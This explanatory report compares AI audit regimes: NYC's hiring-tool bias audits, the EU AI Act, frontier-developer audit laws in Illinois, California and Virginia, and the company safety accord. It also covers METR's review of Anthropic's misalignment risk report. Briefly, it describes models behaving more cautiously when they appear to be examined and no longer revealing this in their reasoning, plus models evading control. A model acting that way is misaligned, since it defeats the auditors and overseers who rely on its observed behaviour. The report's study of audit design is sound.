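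Some tools give scores and leave the selection to a person. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants in the sample.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. The employer in the table could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, as long as it met the other duties. US federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule" in employment cases, generally treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. A ratio of 0.6 or 0.9 therefore does not settle whether an employer has complied with anti-discrimination law.

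#### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. This seems to suggest that fewer than one employer in 20 obeyed the law.

The true rate of compliance is unknown, because many of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts, and they don't have to publish the decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, used no such software, or judged its software to be exempt. The survey calls this "null compliance".

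Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applications. Not all such software makes or shapes decisions, so the two figures don't measure the extent of non-compliance, but such a large gap gives little confidence that companies are complying.

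Even the published audits were hard to find. The city had no central collection that the researchers knew of, and employers put reports in different parts of their websites. Some replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data, so they left it out. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, and applicants who want to know how a tool has treated people like them are unlikely to do the same.

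The strongest evidence on enforcement comes from the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one. Two public bodies therefore reached very different results when looking for breaches of the same short law. The figures don't establish how many companies broke the law, because one company may account for several of the 17 possible breaches and none had been confirmed.

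The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of bias audits among the faults. The department also did little to look for breaches on its own initiative, which matters because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

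### How the two laws compare

| | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Mainly the provider | The employer or employment agency |
| Who carries out the check | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | An independent auditor |
| What they check | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity |
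| Pass mark | The system must meet every requirement, but the Act gives no figure for acceptable bias | None |
| When | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Within the year before use |
| What the public can see | For a hiring tool, the entry in an EU database | A summary of the results |

A company that sells a hiring tool in both New York and the EU could therefore need two checks with little in common. The New York auditor would calculate impact ratios and could ignore the company's risk management. The EU assessor would examine risk management in detail, but might be an employee of the company. The company could include the New York bias figures as evidence in its EU technical file, though they don't cover most of the other requirements and may be based on applicants unlike those in the EU.

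New York's law is the better model for independence and publication. Applicants there can at least see some figures, while applicants in Europe can see that the provider registered the tool but probably not its test results. The EU's rules cover more useful questions. An auditor in New York does not have to consider whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job or whether a recruiter could overrule it.

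The EU also deals with null compliance better. Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request. Authorities can then look for providers that have wrongly exempted themselves. A provider could still fail to register, but one that claimed the exemption through an honest mistake or an optimistic reading of the rules would leave a record.

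New York's experience is also a warning for the EU, which will depend on authorities to catch bad self-assessments. The city department struggled to check whether employers had published a document, and judging whether a provider has managed its risks properly is much harder.

### Do precise criteria make audits more comparable?

Accountants want criteria that different people would apply with consistent results. The impact ratio is highly consistent, since any auditor who receives the records in the table above will report 0.6. The common formula also helped Gerchick and colleagues combine results from different auditors and vendors in one dataset. Combining assessments under the EU Act would be much harder, because one provider might compare error rates and another selection rates.

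However, audits can apply the same precise formula to data that isn't comparable. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that were missing demographic data, poorly explained how data was pooled, or used test data instead of real applicants' records.

Missing data can determine whether an impact ratio meets the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to about 0.74. That is below the rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the auditor calculated the published figure correctly. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this difference in the real audits.

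The EU's Omnibus has removed one obstacle to collecting such data. It lets both providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. But applicants can still decline to answer, so auditors need a rule for reporting on people whose group is unknown.

Pooling records from different employers can hide bias completely. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. The impact ratio for the less favoured sex is 0.6 at each employer. An auditor who combines the records finds that the tool selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 1.0. A third employer that relied on this figure would learn little about how the tool might affect its own applicants.

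The rule for scoring tools has a different weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is again 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11. The criterion is precise, but it measures who scores above the median rather than who gets an interview. Two tools with identical audit results could therefore have very different effects on who gets a job.

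Published audits may also not represent the tools in use. Among the 13 distinct reports from the 2024 survey, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues, and a fifth of the ratios had missing information. The high figure might mean that most tools treat groups fairly evenly, but it might also mean that employers with worse results stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it. More precise arithmetic can't settle this, because the answer depends on the missing audits.

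The claim is therefore true of the calculation but not of the whole audit. To make New York's audits comparable, the city would need to specify just as precisely whose records to use, how to treat missing data, and when auditors may pool data from several employers. It would also need a standard report format and one public place to file every report, both of which Gerchick and colleagues recommend to legislators. Employers that consider themselves exempt should have to register the tool and keep a written explanation that the city can ask to see, much as providers must in the EU.

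Precision also has a drawback, because it is easiest to achieve on a narrow question. New York's law requires audits to cover only sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues describe earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law. Two tools could therefore reject nearly every applicant over 60 without their audits showing it, even if those audits were excellent and fully comparable.

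## What audits are planned for developers of the most capable models?

New York's bias audits and the EU's conformity assessments cover particular products and uses. Legislators and AI companies are now planning audits of frontier developers. The auditors will mainly examine how a company guards against disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Measures in three states

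Illinois, California and Virginia all passed measures on AI auditing in 2026, but only Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) will require companies to undergo an audit. California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) and its companion AB 1405 concern the auditors. Virginia's HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, 2026) only orders a study.

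| | Illinois | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent outside firm with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors on a state register; the state can also designate expert "verification organisations" | Undecided |
| Against what | The law's duties and the developer's own safety framework | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | Possibly best practice for preventing injury and property damage |
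| With what access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 gives no right of access | Undecided |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | The state's criteria for verification organisations | Undecided |
| Timing | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

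#### Illinois

The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that learned to train more efficiently could build an equally capable model below the computing threshold, and its safety framework would not have to cover that model.

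From January 2028, the developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law therefore does not cover bias in a hiring model.

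The developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches one. Illinois lets the developer choose the thresholds.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met all the duties in this part of the law. One of them is to comply with its own framework, so the developer's promises become audit criteria. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that senior staff will review the results of a test for biological weapons risk before every release, the auditor can ask for the results and the record of the review, and compare their dates with the release date. The developer must also avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor may have to consider whether the developer's public account of its safety is fair.

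While the bill was in committee, the Republican leader of the Illinois Senate complained that it would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then tightened the bill to require that the auditor have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The law doesn't specify these standards. It also creates no licence or register for auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

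Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the law does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design. Professional rules would generally prevent an accountant from doing this, but a technical evaluator who isn't an accountant may have no such rules.

The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with any other materials reasonably necessary. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for details of a weapons test, but an auditor who leaves without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

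The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the methods and the kind of information examined, which should help readers judge how thorough the audit was. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it with a summary. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it explains why. The copy it sends to the state has the same redactions, so officials may know little more than the public.

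A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An unfavourable public report may worry such a company more than the penalty. However, the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear long after January 2028.

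Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

#### California

SB 813 covers auditors of any AI system, not just frontier models. California's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider their technical staff and independence, and must have a procedure for suspending any organisation that misrepresents facts in its audit reports.

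SB 813 does not require companies to hire a verification organisation, but it gives those that do a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This seems a sensible compromise, because complete protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to look for the easiest audit available.

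Under SB 813, verification organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their funding. The bill does not require anyone to publish the audits, so the public may be able to learn an auditor's methods but not its findings.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 2029 without registering, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the register is due a year later. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore start work before California has assessed anyone.

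#### Virginia

Virginia's governor approved HB 797 on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The bill directs a legislative commission to study whether the state could develop a framework for verification organisations. The commission must also study licensing, but only if it recommends such a framework. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the bill as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation, which goes further than the bill's text.

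The commission must also consider whether levels of risk can be measured. This matters more than licensing, because even a licensed auditor needs a way to measure risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

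The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed the following deadlines with the administration, as Stan reports:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
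| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check its compliance |

Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. Starting early lets the auditor point out draft standards that nobody could check. But if the auditor also writes the standards, it will be judging its own work.

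The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the omissions are important because one company could keep its promise by paying for a two-week review of its documents, while another gave a team of specialists six months with its models and staff. None of the five deadlines is for publishing a report or acting on its findings.

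### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may supply some of the missing detail themselves. They reportedly plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays these plans from a report in The Information, a technology news publication.

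The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas the new body would have no federal oversight. The AI companies had wanted such oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

Common standards would make the accord's audits easier to compare, and engineers at these companies know more than most officials about how frontier models fail. The certification of auditors is the weak point, because a firm that had criticised Google's controls might have to ask a body founded by Google to renew its certificate. An independent board and published reasons for refusing a certificate would reduce this danger, but the reports do not describe such safeguards or explain how the body would enforce its standards.

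### What would a rigorous audit involve?

The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, its director, Miles Brundage, and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to information that the company does not publish.

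AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that it has never released a model before it finished testing it for biological weapons risks. Near the bottom of the scale, an auditor might study one model and rely largely on test records the developer supplies. Further up, the auditor might compare those records with the company's computer logs, interview the testers and look at other models, including any that only employees use. At the top, the auditor would have to be able to detect forged logs or a model the company had hidden.

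This example suggests why Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. Even if a developer produces genuine records for every model it discloses, the auditor still has to establish that there are no others.

The levels would be useful in contracts and reports. Under the Illinois law or the accord, a customer could learn that two developers had both passed an audit without knowing that one audit was far more thorough. A stated level would show the difference. The level would also be easy to misuse, because it measures how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could still find that a developer's controls are very poor.

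An auditor with thorough access still needs good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend and to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. An effective assessment therefore needs, at a minimum, good evidence that its tests measure the danger in question, a clear statement of the uses it covers, and an explanation of why the auditor chose some risks over others. For example, an auditor who finds that a model refuses to answer 100 questions about pathogens should be able to show that the questions resemble those an attacker would ask.

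### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an early example of such work, its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

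METR examined the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report and saw some examples that the company had withheld from the public version. Its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its training of the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

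METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but it did so because the models' capabilities are still limited. Its agreement is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work. METR's reason for agreeing will also become weaker as the models improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that auditors need non-public information, at least for this kind of claim. However, it is only one case, and Anthropic was willing to show METR material that reflected badly on it, which a less cooperative company might not do.

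A developer could pass an audit under the Illinois law with a risk assessment that METR considered inadequate. In Anthropic's case, the auditor would mainly check whether the company had assessed the risk as its framework promised. The auditor would have reason to examine the claim of low risk if it might be materially misleading, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Whose criteria should auditors use?

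Illinois relies heavily on each developer's own framework. Suppose two developers use the same test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. One promises extra safeguards if a model scores 50%, and the other if it scores 80%. Each then trains a model that scores 60%. The first developer must add safeguards and the second can release its model without them, yet auditors could truthfully report that both had complied.

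This system can also penalise caution, because a developer that makes ten strict promises has more chances to fail an audit than one that makes three vague ones. If a promise becomes inconvenient, the developer can change its framework, although Illinois requires it to publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

The best argument for using companies' frameworks is that nobody knows enough to write good fixed rules. If a legislature had chosen a particular test in 2024, for example, auditors might now have to use one that all new models pass or all fail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while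 public bodies verify what they say. The evidence can later inform stricter rules.

External criteria are still possible for the better-understood parts of the problem. From 2028, the Illinois law will require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which could include ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These cover responsibilities and records much more fully than biological weapons. An auditor could apply common criteria to the basics, such as who can stop a release, and use the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor should also be free to say that a threshold looks too high. Otherwise, the public may mistake a finding of compliance for approval of the threshold.

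### Who should pay for the audit?

Illinois and California both let the audited company pay the auditor, but neither allows the fee to depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable firm the next year, which puts pressure on an auditor who wants to keep the contract. The pressure is especially strong when there are so few clients. If an audit firm serves three frontier developers that pay similar fees, it could lose a third of its frontier business by offending one.

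The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to protect their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's collapse gave other firms a reason to be careful, but the threat of ruin did not make Andersen careful enough. Reputation also works best when failures come to light, and a bad audit of a frontier developer might go unnoticed for years, possibly until a catastrophe revealed it.

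A public body could collect the fees and assign the auditors. Illinois plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law, and could collect audit fees in a similar way. The body would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and developers should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest. These problems seem easier to solve than an auditor's dependence on a client that can replace it every year.

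### How much should auditors see?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports objections from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

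He exaggerates, since documents can reveal things that employees have forgotten or would prefer not to mention. But the Illinois law is vulnerable to his criticism because it gives auditors a right to materials and does not mention interviews. An auditor could ask for a record explaining why the company released a model despite a worrying test result. If nobody wrote one, the only way to learn the reason may be to ask the people who made the decision.

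Chiodo also fears that evaluators who work in a company's office and befriend its staff will become reluctant to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet an outsider who visits once a year may not know what to ask for. Audit firms could rotate the people they place in a company and have someone who has never worked there review their findings. This would reduce the risk of capture while keeping the knowledge evaluators gain on site.

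Amodei wants Anthropic to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These categories are reasonable in principle, because a report that explained how to bypass a safeguard would do harm. But "proprietary" could describe almost anything about how a model works. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. It would help if the auditor could state publicly whether the redactions changed the report's meaning, without revealing the redacted content.

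### Can auditors keep up with the models?

A model may behave differently when it appears to be under examination. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. An auditor who tests a model from the developer's office may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

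Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's work when the model has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they occur. Samples show how a model currently behaves with real users, but tests can show what it might do in a dangerous situation that has not yet arisen. Auditors should therefore test how a model responds to a request for a nerve agent before a real user makes one.

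Annual audits can also become outdated, because a developer may replace its main model several times a year. Findings about the company's procedures should stay valid for longer, although a procedure that worked for a chatbot may not suit a model that acts for days without supervision.

More frequent tests are possible. Desai describes a new service from the US accountants' institute and AIUC that combines a conventional report on a company's controls with certification of its AI agents. Testers re-examine the agents every quarter. That schedule would be hard to staff for frontier models because skilled people are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and developers are competing for the same experts.

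It might be better to tie some of the audit work to releases. The Illinois law will require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. If an auditor checked that summary before release, the annual audit could concentrate on the company's procedures. This would delay each release somewhat, and auditors would need the authority to take more time when a test produced a result they could not explain.

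## Where do the frameworks agree, and where do they differ?

An auditor checking a frontier developer in Illinois and one checking a hiring tool in New York would do almost entirely different work. The broader frameworks have much more in common. Under most of them, an organisation should name the people responsible for an AI system, manage its risks, check its data and keep records. It should also test the system before use, monitor it afterwards and ensure that people oversee it.

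### The common ground

Dhiman compared ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act and found that they agree on most of these subjects. Dhiman also added suppliers to the list, because all three documents increasingly cover models and data that an organisation gets from someone else.

Auditors working under different frameworks can also use some of the same evidence. On responsibility, for example, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* tells auditors to collect organisation charts and policies on who has authority over the system, then interview staff to see whether they understand these documents. An ISO auditor checking a company's leadership, or an EU assessor checking a provider's quality management system, could use the same charts and ask many of the same questions.

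The agreement is weaker evidence that these practices work than it might seem. The bodies read one another's documents, so an idea that appears in five frameworks may have started in one. GAO cites Singapore's model framework, the joint paper by five European audit offices and principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Dhiman describes the OECD principles as part of the common foundation for the other three documents.

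Narrow laws include few of the elements these frameworks share. For example, an auditor under New York City's Local Law 144 calculates selection rates but doesn't have to ask who is responsible for the tool or whether anyone monitors it between audits.

### Transparent to whom?

Frameworks that use the same word may still call for different evidence. Suppose a software company sells a loan-scoring model to a bank, and an auditor has to decide whether the model is transparent.

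Under GAO's framework, the auditor checks what outsiders can find out about the system's purpose, the uses it is not meant for, its design and its limits. The auditor reads the organisation's public website and may survey people affected by the system to learn whether the information reached them.

Under the AI Act, the auditor would look mainly at what the software company tells the bank. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the Act's main transparency duties for these systems require the provider to inform the deployer. The auditor would use the instructions for use as evidence, and the borrower may never see them. What the bank must tell the borrower depends more on EU consumer credit law, which applies whenever the score involves automated data processing.

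The software company could therefore give the bank excellent instructions while borrowers learn nothing, or the bank could have a clear public website but staff who don't understand the model's limits. An auditor who found the model "transparent" under one framework would have little evidence that it was transparent under the other.

Verma and colleagues separate transparency from explainability and auditability, which people often confuse with it. A system is explainable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions, and auditable if an independent person can assess it. A bank could publish its model's entire design and still be unable to explain why it rejected an applicant. It could also keep everything secret from the public but give an auditor full access.

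### The main frameworks compared

The table describes each framework as an auditor would normally use it. The EU row covers AI for a listed use, such as hiring or credit, where the provider carries out its own assessment.

| Framework | Subject | Source of criteria | Legal force | Auditor | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO framework | An agency and its AI system | Law, other standards and the agency's own aims | Guidance | Government auditors | Documents, data samples, interviews | Findings and recommendations |
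| IIA framework | An organisation's use of AI | Mostly its own policies and controls | Guidance | Internal auditors | Documents, interviews, tests of controls | Report to the board |
| ISAE 3000 | Whatever the engagement covers, often a company's statement | Law, a recognised body or the company | Binding on accountants who use it | Outside accountant | Records, recalculation, enquiries | Limited or reasonable assurance |
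| ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI management system | The standard and the company's own risk limits | Voluntary | Certifier | Interviews, observation, sampled records | Certificate |
| NIST AI RMF | Management of AI risks | The framework's outcomes and the organisation's own targets | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | An AI system and its provider's procedures | The Act, supported by harmonised standards | Binding from December 2027 | The provider | Technical file and quality management system | Declaration of conformity |
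| Local Law 144 | Results of a hiring tool | A formula set by the city | Binding | Independent auditor | Selection or scoring records | Published ratios, with no pass mark |
| Illinois SB 315 | A frontier developer's safety practices | The law and the developer's own framework | Audits from 2028 | Outside firm | Materials reasonably necessary | Public report on compliance |

In most rows, the audited organisation writes at least some of the criteria. None of the frameworks combines a common measure with a numerical pass mark. New York's law comes closest, as it prescribes a formula but sets no minimum result.

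Audits of frontier models depend on companies' own criteria because good alternatives are lacking. Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria that is both widely accepted and detailed enough. They suggest that auditors combine law, international standards, industry practice and the company's commitments, and ask experts to fill the gaps.

### Three differences that wording can't remove

The frameworks differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they understand risk, and these differences would remain even if all the bodies used the same vocabulary. Dhiman argues that tables linking one framework's requirements to another's tend to hide them.

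#### Legal status

A company that ignores NIST's framework faces no penalty from NIST. A company that fails an ISO audit may lose its certificate and perhaps some customers. A company that breaks the AI Act can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

Even if a voluntary standard copied the Act's text, a certifier would have no authority to decide whether a company has obeyed the law. The law has to give the standard legal effect. In the EU, a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it.

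A voluntary certificate is some evidence that a provider has working procedures, which the Act also requires, but it does not establish that a particular system meets the Act's requirements. Dhiman goes slightly too far in calling it a "category error" to treat such a certificate as evidence of compliance.

#### The thing governed

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, while the AI Act covers particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. NIST built its framework around managing risk during a system's life.

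Suppose a bank has a policy of checking all training data for errors. An ISO auditor would want to see the policy and a few examples of its use. An EU assessor would want the record of the check on one particular model's data. The policy can't replace a missing record, and a perfect record for one model doesn't show that the bank checked the data for its other models.

The frameworks can also apply to different companies for the same AI system. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that a bank using a system bought from a vendor is ordinarily a deployer, so the vendor is responsible for the conformity assessment even if the bank holds an ISO certificate. This may change if the bank substantially modifies the system or uses it for another purpose.

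#### The idea of risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by whether its intended purpose is on a list. The list includes AI that judges people's creditworthiness but excludes AI that detects financial fraud (*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, 2025). A bank could use similar models for both purposes. A customer wrongly flagged as a fraudster might suffer more than one wrongly refused a small loan, but only the loan model would be high-risk under this part of the list.

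NIST advises organisations to measure risk in the setting where they use a system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each company to assess risk against its own objectives and limits. The law could therefore class a loan-scoring model as high-risk even if the bank's own assessment rates it low-risk.

The Act also requires providers to assess the actual risks of a high-risk system, so the contrast is only partial. But whether that duty applies depends largely on whether the system is on the list, and some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk.

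A list is predictable and hard for a company to dispute, but it can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to include. Measuring the risk can reveal that danger, but the result depends on the skill and honesty of whoever does the measuring. Dhiman recommends recording both results and never letting a low measurement override the legal category. This is sound, because averaging "high" and "low" to get "medium" would be wrong in law and give the bank's engineers no useful information.

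### One loan-scoring system, four audits

Suppose a state-owned bank in the EU builds a model to score applications for loans of up to €2,000. It plans to start using the model in 2028, after the AI Act's duties for listed uses begin. Three facts about the model matter:

- The bank allows a gap of up to five percentage points between approval rates for men and women. In a test on 10,000 past applications, half from each sex, the model approved 3,100 men (62%) and 2,950 women (59%).
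- People over 60 make up 15% of the bank's applicants but only 3% of the training records.
- Loan officers can't overrule the model. The bank recorded this in its risk assessment, and a manager accepted the risk because the loans are small.

#### A GAO-style audit

The national audit office can examine the bank because the state owns it. The office decides to use GAO's questions, so its auditors ask how the bank chose the model's variables, particularly sensitive ones such as age. They also check whether the bank separates the ordinary risks of lending, such as default, from the risks that the model adds.

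An expert at GAO's forum recommended judging data against the organisation's own definition of bias. GAO adds that this definition should reflect the effects the system might have in use. The bank's definition covers only sex, so the auditors criticise both the definition and the shortage of older people in the data. They also recommend letting loan officers overrule the model. The bank has to respond to these findings in public, but it doesn't receive a pass or fail.

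#### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

The certifier examines how the bank manages all its AI, and its auditors include the loan model in their sample. They find a risk assessment, a test result within the bank's limit and the manager's signature.

The auditors may ask why the impact assessment overlooked older applicants and record a minor nonconformity. The bank can respond with an acceptable correction plan. ISO sets no limit on the risk a manager may accept, so the lack of an override need not prevent certification, and the bank gets its certificate.

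#### EU conformity assessment

The bank built the model, so it is the provider and must do the assessment itself. It can't realistically use a notified body instead, because the European Union's codes for designating these bodies don't include credit scoring.

The employee who carries out the assessment finds that nobody can overrule the score. The Act requires effective human oversight, and a manager can't waive a legal requirement by accepting the risk. The bank therefore can't properly sign the declaration of conformity until it changes the system.

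The Act also requires the bank to check its data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. According to *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, the Act leaves other EU legislation to determine what counts as discrimination. The assessor therefore can't rely on the bank's five-point limit, and may need a lawyer as well as a statistician.

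#### An accountant's engagement

The bank also publishes a statement that approval rates for men and women in its test differed by no more than five percentage points. It hires an accountant to report on the statement with reasonable assurance.

The accountant traces a sample of results to the original applications, confirms which version of the model the bank tested and recalculates the two rates. The gap is three points, so the accountant gives an unmodified conclusion. Before taking the job, the accountant should have asked whether readers also needed to know about age. This evidence would not support a statement that the model was fair to everyone.

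#### Do the results contradict one another?

| Audit | What the auditor judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO-style audit | How the bank manages the model and its data | Criticism over age and human oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The bank's AI management system | Certificate |
| EU conformity assessment | The model against the AI Act | Fails until staff can overrule the model |
| Accountant's engagement | One statement about one test | Unmodified conclusion |

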